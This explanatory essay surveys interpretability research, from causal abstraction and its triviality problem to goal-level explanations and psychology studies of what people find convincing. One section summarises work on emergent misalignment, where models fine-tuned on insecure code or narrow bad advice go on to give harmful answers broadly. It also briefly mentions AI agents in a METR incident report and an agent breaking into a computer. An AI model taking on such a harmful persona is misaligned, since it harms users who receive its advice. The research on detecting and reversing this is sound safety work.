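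In the school method for adding 27 and 64, the units add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens then add up to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 91. If we set the carry to 0, the method gives 81. Adding 18 and 11 produces no carry. So if a network uses the school method, we should be able to copy whatever represents the carry from its run on 18 and 11 into its run on 27 and 64, and get 81.

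More generally, we can intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and make the change in the algorithm. Both must give the same result:

τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates network states into algorithm states. In the example, i transplants the state, ω(i) sets the carry to 0, and both sides should give 81.

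This is a middle position between naming parts and ignoring them. The explanation refers only to the carry, but something in the network has to play its role. Versions of the theory differ in how precisely we have to locate it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that we can't tell from an exact match under interventions where in the network each step of the algorithm is. A stricter version, called constructive abstraction, assigns each step its own separate group of network variables.

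In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this theory to argue that computational explanations are a kind of causal explanation. Following Woodward, they hold that explaining something means saying what would have made it different. An algorithm can explain behaviour in this way because we can change its steps. For example, saying that a child adds by carrying implies what answer the child would give if the carry were left out. The carry is a cause in the same sense as a neuron is, but at a higher level.

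On this view, a bare function isn't a computational explanation, because it has no steps to change. This conclusion depends on accepting Woodward's theory. A follower of Hall might say that the neurons produced the answer, even though the answer depends on the carry. Geiger and colleagues also mention that Piccinini denies that computational explanation is causal.

In one of their examples, a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that stood for these checks in a trained network. They did find variables that stood for them after rotating the network's state so that each new variable was a mixture of neurons. The parts that an algorithm corresponds to may therefore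 be directions in the network's activity rather than neurons.

### Any algorithm in any network

Once we allow rotations, we might also allow more complicated translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that causal abstraction becomes trivial if we allow every reversible translation. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under a few mild conditions. For example, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps.

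The lookup table has no carry, but an experimenter could translate "set the carry to 0 in 27 + 64" as "move to the entry for 17 + 64", which is 81. If the experimenter matches every such change to a suitable entry, the table passes the test for the school method. The experimenter has to work out each answer beforehand to know which entry to choose, so the school method is in the translation rather than the table.

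Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any computation. Many philosophers thought that requiring the right causal relations would solve it. The new proof shows that this requirement isn't enough, as Geiger and colleagues accept.

The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations for Pythia models on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they tested checks which of two orders the names occur in and chooses a name accordingly. It matched even models with random weights almost perfectly, though these had learned nothing. It also matched, less closely, the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The translations had presumably learned the task themselves.

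One reply is to allow only simple translations. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, the match improved as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. We would expect this if the test measured something about the model. But they point out that nobody has a principled reason for this limit, since networks may well represent some things in more complicated ways.

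Another reply is that a translation should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible translations failed when the test sentences contained new names. Proving that a translation exists also doesn't mean anyone can find it. For one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on a small network, even their most flexible translations did no better than chance, though they attribute this to the translations' limited capacity.

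Geiger and colleagues prefer this second reply. They accept that a network may implement an enormous number of algorithms in the minimal sense, because each translation gives an experimenter control over the outputs. But they argue that not all of these algorithms are good explanations. We usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after more training, and a translation that only stores the right answers doesn't help us predict this.

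This seems right for prediction, but it is less satisfying if we want to know what happened on one occasion. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to imagine demanding more than their kind of causal explanation for one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But even within those limits, the table and the adder differ, because in the unaltered run on 27 and 64 the adder computed a carry and the table didn't. This remains true of that run even if a translation can make the table behave as if it had a carry.

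### A carry that the model doesn't use

Simple translations can mislead us too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They didn't find one using only rotations. When they allowed a little more freedom, by also stretching and skewing the state in two dimensions after the rotation, the model passed the test well in some layers.

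When the researchers mapped those two dimensions, they found two unrelated directions. Sums with and without a carry differed along the first, but moving the state along it didn't affect the answer. Moving the state along the second raised or lowered the answer by 10, even though the two kinds of sum didn't differ along it. The translation had turned differences along the first direction into changes along the second. Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem, but in their case the second direction stayed dormant on ordinary inputs, while a direction like this one may be active on some.

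Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions had almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions could have a larger role, hidden by backups elsewhere in the model. Stronger evidence is that the method could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which no sensible way of adding would do. In Pythia-1B, it linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was plural, although English verbs do not depend on the subject's gender.

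Another check looks at the model's state before anyone intervenes, rather than at whether an intervention changes the output. In the search for the real link between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the states for ordinary sentences already lay in the region for the right verb form, but in the false cases they didn't. The state's original position is therefore evidence about whether the model uses a step. A formal explanation can leave out the parts, but we may still have to look at their activity in the unaltered run to find out whether the explanation is true.

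### Comparing networks without finding their algorithm

We can sometimes learn that two networks work the same way before we know how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) start from the idea that two algorithms are the same, at a given level of detail, if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they take a network and alter components that play no role in its behaviour on the task, which produces a variant that should work in the same way. They then check whether the original's internal states are closer to the variant's or to those of a second network, allowing for linear transformations. If the variant's are always closer, the original and the second network score 0. If the variant's are closer only half the time, the second network is as similar to the original as the variant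 is, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose underlying programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 networks. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method also detected the broader similarity among the sorting programs.

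On the task with Mary and John, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one that works the same way.

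The method still depends partly on knowing the parts. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components they could safely alter, and they relied on circuits that others had found. If those circuits are incomplete, some of the variants may not work quite the same way as the original. We could also know that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M use the same algorithm without knowing which heads in the larger model wrote a particular name.

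## Does a goal-level description explain behaviour as well as the parts do?

An algorithm gives the steps by which a network gets from a prompt to an answer. A goal-level description leaves out both the steps and the parts, and explains the answer by a task, aim or character. We often explain people's behaviour this way. If a friend crosses the road to a bakery, "she wants bread" usually explains why better than an account of her leg muscles would.

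### Levels and stances

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. For a cash register, the computational level covers what it computes and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the items. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and which steps it takes, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the gears or circuits that perform those steps.

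Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. His computational level includes both the function a system computes, which explains little by itself, and the reason for computing it. We can often use that reason to work out how a good solution would behave, and then check whether the system behaves that way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances we can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we reason from its physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent and expect it to do whatever would be rational given its beliefs and desires. Liquin and Lombrozo quote Dennett's example of an alarm clock in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*. Someone who recognises an unfamiliar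 object as an alarm clock can press a few buttons and expect a noise some hours later, without knowing any of the physics. Similarly, a chess player can often predict a computer's next move by looking for the strongest one.

These shortcuts work only while the system behaves as we assume. If the alarm doesn't ring, we can tell from the design stance that something is wrong, but we may have to open the clock to find out what.

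We gain little by saying that GPT-2 small wants to name the person who gets the drink. The intentional stance is more tempting when a system works towards a result for hours. In an August 2026 incident report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explained the behaviour of a group of AI agents by their apparent motive.

### Errors that follow from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked at Marr's computational level. They asked what behaviour we should expect from a system trained to predict the next word of internet text. Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, stores thousands of seeds each year, so we would expect it to remember places well. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds.

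Their most striking prediction concerned tasks in which probability shouldn't matter. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one right decoding. But a system that learned to predict text should lean towards decodings that are likely sentences. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

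P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding, and the second measures how common that decoding is as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, it would give every wrong decoding a first factor of zero, and the second factor wouldn't matter. When the model has learned it imperfectly, several candidates remain, and the second factor helps to decide between them.

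In one test, the correct decoding contained the odd name "Annathon", but GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the coded letters fit "Annathon" nine times as well, but "Annabeth" is 100 times as common. Multiplying fit by frequency then gives the wrong name a score about 11 times as high.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They took likely sentences from a news site and made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words and then shuffling them. They also compared common versions of a task with rare versions that are no more complex. These are some of GPT-4's results:

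| Task | Easier condition | Right answers | Harder condition | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Likely sentence | 51% | Unlikely sentence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence | 97% | Unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | Most common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely sentence | 21% | Unlikely sentence | 11% |

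In the last row, the input varies in probability. The researchers had expected input probability to matter less than output probability, and they found that it had no significant effect for GPT-3.5.

The kinds of mistake also fit the explanation. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, but a shift of 12 is rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but almost unrelated to the message.

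This is a success for a goal-level account. The researchers made a prediction that could have failed, and it held across many tasks for two models whose weights they couldn't inspect. A circuit for decoding one cipher wouldn't have helped them predict what happens when a model reverses a list. But they could predict only that unlikely sentences would be harder, not that GPT-4 would get 13% of them right or which letter it would get wrong.

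A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason in steps before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. On the original tests, it did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. The difference reappeared when the researchers made the tests harder, such as by asking it to sort words that all began with "i". Sometimes the only difference was in how much the model reasoned. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens.

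McCoy and colleagues consider both the improvement and the remaining errors consistent with their approach, since OpenAI optimised the model for reasoning and probably for next-word prediction too. Their interpretation is reasonable, but this is a weaker test than the original one, because if two training goals have opposite effects, almost any mix of improvement and remaining errors will fit.

They also suggest two ways probability could affect the model. It might favour likely words while writing out its reasoning, or it might favour likely answers when choosing between lines of reasoning. We can't tell these apart from the accuracy figures, and OpenAI revealed only the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, shows its reasoning. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept questioning the result because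 it "does not make sense in English". This fits the second suggestion, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to how it reached its answer. To decide between the two, we would need to know more about the intermediate steps, and we can't learn that from the training goal.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may decode such ciphers without errors. The results still show that one can predict a pattern of errors from a training goal.

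### Predicting a network from an ideal learner

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions about much simpler networks. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The researchers trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. During training, the balls always come from a fixed collection of urns.

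There are two sensible strategies. A memorising learner assumes that the urn is one of those from training and uses the draws to work out which. A generalising learner assumes that the urn could contain any mixture and relies mostly on the proportions drawn so far. Suppose training used two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the network is then given six red draws and four blue. These draws are 81 times as likely to come from the first urn as from the second, so a memorising learner gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. A generalising learner that starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely gives it a 58% chance.

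Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's behaviour as a mixture of the two:

prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

If p is one half, the network in the example should give red a 74% chance. The researchers calculate p from how an ideal learner would weigh the two strategies, given how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. Memorising hundreds of urns is complicated, so networks trained on many urns tend to generalise. But memorising fits the training data better, and fit counts for more as training goes on. Some networks therefore generalise at first and switch to memorising later.

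The researchers report that this account, with only three adjustable numbers and no access to the weights, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. They also used it to derive a new prediction, which they confirmed, that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

This explains why the network has one strategy and not the other, which a diagram of the finished network wouldn't. But the equation would fit two networks that worked differently inside. One might carry out both strategies and average the results, while another might use a single procedure that gives intermediate answers. Someone who wanted to edit a network to stop it from memorising would have to know which kind it was. The method also depends on knowing the training tasks exactly. Nobody can list the tasks in the text used to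 train a large language model, so it isn't clear how far the approach extends.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions can also lead us to credit a network with too much. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next positions of planets in orbits simulated with Newton's laws. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it hadn't encountered before, so we might conclude that it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

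To test this, the researchers trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already used Newton's laws should have needed only these few examples to predict the forces well, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that matched its predictions, they found one that made no physical sense, and they found different formulas for different parts of the data.

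They developed a general version of this test, the inductive bias probe. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the position, train the network briefly on each, and see how it extends what it has learned to new sequences. They then measure two things:

- how often it gives the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same position
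- how often it gives different answers to two sequences that lead to different positions

A network that always gave the same answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The Othello networks extended their answers based mainly on which moves were legal next, and less on the whole position. They were originally trained only to predict moves.

Vafa and colleagues compare the orbit network to Johannes Kepler, who predicted the planets' paths from geometric patterns before Newton explained them. The comparison suggests why it is a mistake to infer from the network's task that it uses Newton's laws. The network predicts positions well because it was trained to, but there is more than one way to do that. McCoy and colleagues avoid this mistake because their predictions depend only on the training task, not on how a network carries it out.

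The researchers exposed the false explanation without naming any parts. They chose not to examine the network's internals, arguing that these are hard to understand in large models and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Their test has a weakness, since the extra training changes the weights. The network might have contained information about forces that a short period of training failed to use. The test also reveals little about what the network did instead. The researchers say it behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks, but someone would probably have to look inside to find out what those rules are.

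### A character trait with features behind it

Saying that a model gives harmful advice because it has a harmful character may only repeat what needs explaining, as in the opium example. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows how to give this kind of explanation more content.

Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers got the same effect by training models on bad advice in a single field, such as health. This makes more sense if the models had taken on the character of someone who would give such advice than if they had learned only to give bad advice in that field.

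The researchers compared the models' activations before and after the extra training, using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features. Several features had become more active, and the most important of these normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model made it give harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers less common. The feature's activity also helped predict which models had become misaligned.

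Here the two descriptions support each other. The trait explains why bad advice in one field should lead to bad advice in another, which isn't obvious from the feature's activation. The feature makes the trait more than a new name for the harmful answers, because the researchers could measure it separately from those answers and change it. "Persona" may still not be quite the right word for what the feature represents, and strengthening a feature can push a model into states it wouldn't otherwise enter.

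Knowing the feature gave the researchers a way to control the behaviour. They could also largely restore a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred good examples, which doesn't require knowing about the feature. People who understand a model's behaviour only at the level of goals and traits can change its instructions or its training, and often this is enough. But they can't change one step in the computation while leaving the rest alone.

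### Should researchers start from the parts?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on individual components has had too much attention. In their view, large models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough to understand. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

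They add that the field has a poor record. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but its results hardly changed when researchers randomized some of the classifier's layers. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, took months to find components for one task, and these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

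The record is a fair reason for caution, but the argument about length is weaker than it seems, because it counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, and the circuit for "Mary" concerns only one pattern of behaviour. The argument also applies at least as much to goals and traits, since "It has taken on a harmful persona" is shorter than any circuit and leaves out more exceptions.

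Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. They point out that models often behave much the same when entire layers are removed, and infer that isolated components reveal little. But McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for the loss of one that was doing important work. And a pattern that researchers can single out and alter is itself a larger component. Similarly, weather forecasters ignore single molecules but still divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours. So the disagreement is more about the size of the parts than about whether to look for any.

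Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the other side in an April 2025 essay, where he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the comparison supports their view, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have moved closer to the critics' position. In March 2025 they announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, and later that year they set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now choose a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge it by whether it helps, rather than aiming for a complete account of how a network works. That may be a sensible way to allocate effort, but it doesn't settle which explanations are better, because a detector can reliably flag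 harmful requests even if nobody can explain why it works.

David Chalmers proposes a way to combine the two levels in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a program to pass its tests. One of his goals is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Dennett's intentional stance uses the same vocabulary, but for Dennett, if we can reliably predict a system by treating it as having beliefs, there is no further question about whether it really has them. Chalmers also considers evidence from inside the system, such as features from sparse autoencoders. If thought logging worked, it would give us goal-level explanations whose truth depended partly on a network's internal states, though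 researchers would still need a way to tell which states amount to wanting something.

### What people find convincing

Some of the disagreement may come from how people think about causes. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, told 64 people a set of stories. In one, Alice throws a ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob is about to pull out the plug, but Carol steps on the cord and stops him, so the music starts. The music depends on both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's action is physically connected to it. Carol's action is a case of double prevention, because she prevents Bob from preventing the music.

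People found it about equally appropriate to say that Alice and Carol each caused the music when both acted on purpose, but more appropriate to say it of Alice when both acted by accident. A later experiment found a similar but weaker effect with parts of objects and traits of animals. People rated a cause that worked by double prevention higher if its function was to bring about the effect than if it did so incidentally.

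Lombrozo explains this with a comparison from William James. Iron filings separated from a magnet by a card just press against the card, whereas Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. When we think of something as having a goal, we expect it to reach the same result by another route if necessary, so the route it actually takes matters less to us.

The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also work by double prevention. If these findings carry over to networks, someone who thinks the features' job is to let the model answer may be more willing to call them a cause than someone who is tracing what fed into the answer, even if the two agree on every fact about the network.

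People also tend to prefer explanations of how a thing works to explanations of how it came to exist. In *What is a 'mechanism'?*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) showed 100 adults short clips, including one of an owl turning its head almost all the way round. The adults mostly wanted to know how the twisting works, not how the neck came to exist. Another 100 adults compared the two kinds of explanation for each clip and tended to find the one about how the thing works more informative. In *Understanding ‘How’*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) found that explanations of how a thing works also do better against explanations of its purpose than accounts of its origins do. By analogy, people might prefer a description of a network's circuit to an account of how training produced it.

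But the kind of explanation people prefer depends on the subject. *I don't know if you did it, but I know why* reports two experiments on crimes, in which people preferred hearing about the culprit's motive to hearing how the crime was done. An AI agent that breaks into a computer is somewhat like both the owl and a burglar, so it is hard to guess which explanation most people would want.

People can have good reasons to prefer explanations that give a mechanism. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) describes the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna. About 10% of the women who gave birth in one clinic died of fever, against less than 4% in another. Semmelweis discovered that doctors in the first clinic were carrying material from autopsies on their hands. Someone who knew only the death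 rates couldn't have predicted whether moving the doctors to another building would help, but someone who knew the mechanism could predict that it wouldn't and that handwashing would. In five experiments with 1,730 people, information about a mechanism affected how good people thought an explanation was more than how strong they thought the causal relationship was. It also helped them generalise to very different cases more than correlations did.

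Preferring an explanation still doesn't prove that it is better, or even true. In five studies with 852 people, Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were more likely to accept a false explanation by purpose if the thing seemed well suited to that purpose. For example, earthworms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun, but it sounds plausible that they do it to aerate the soil, because tunnels let air in well. Liquin and Lombrozo also describe earlier experiments in which people who had been thinking about what things are for overestimated their understanding of how those things work.

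Explanations that name parts can mislead us in the same way. For example, the label on the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small suggested a cause of the model's failures, but ablation didn't confirm it.
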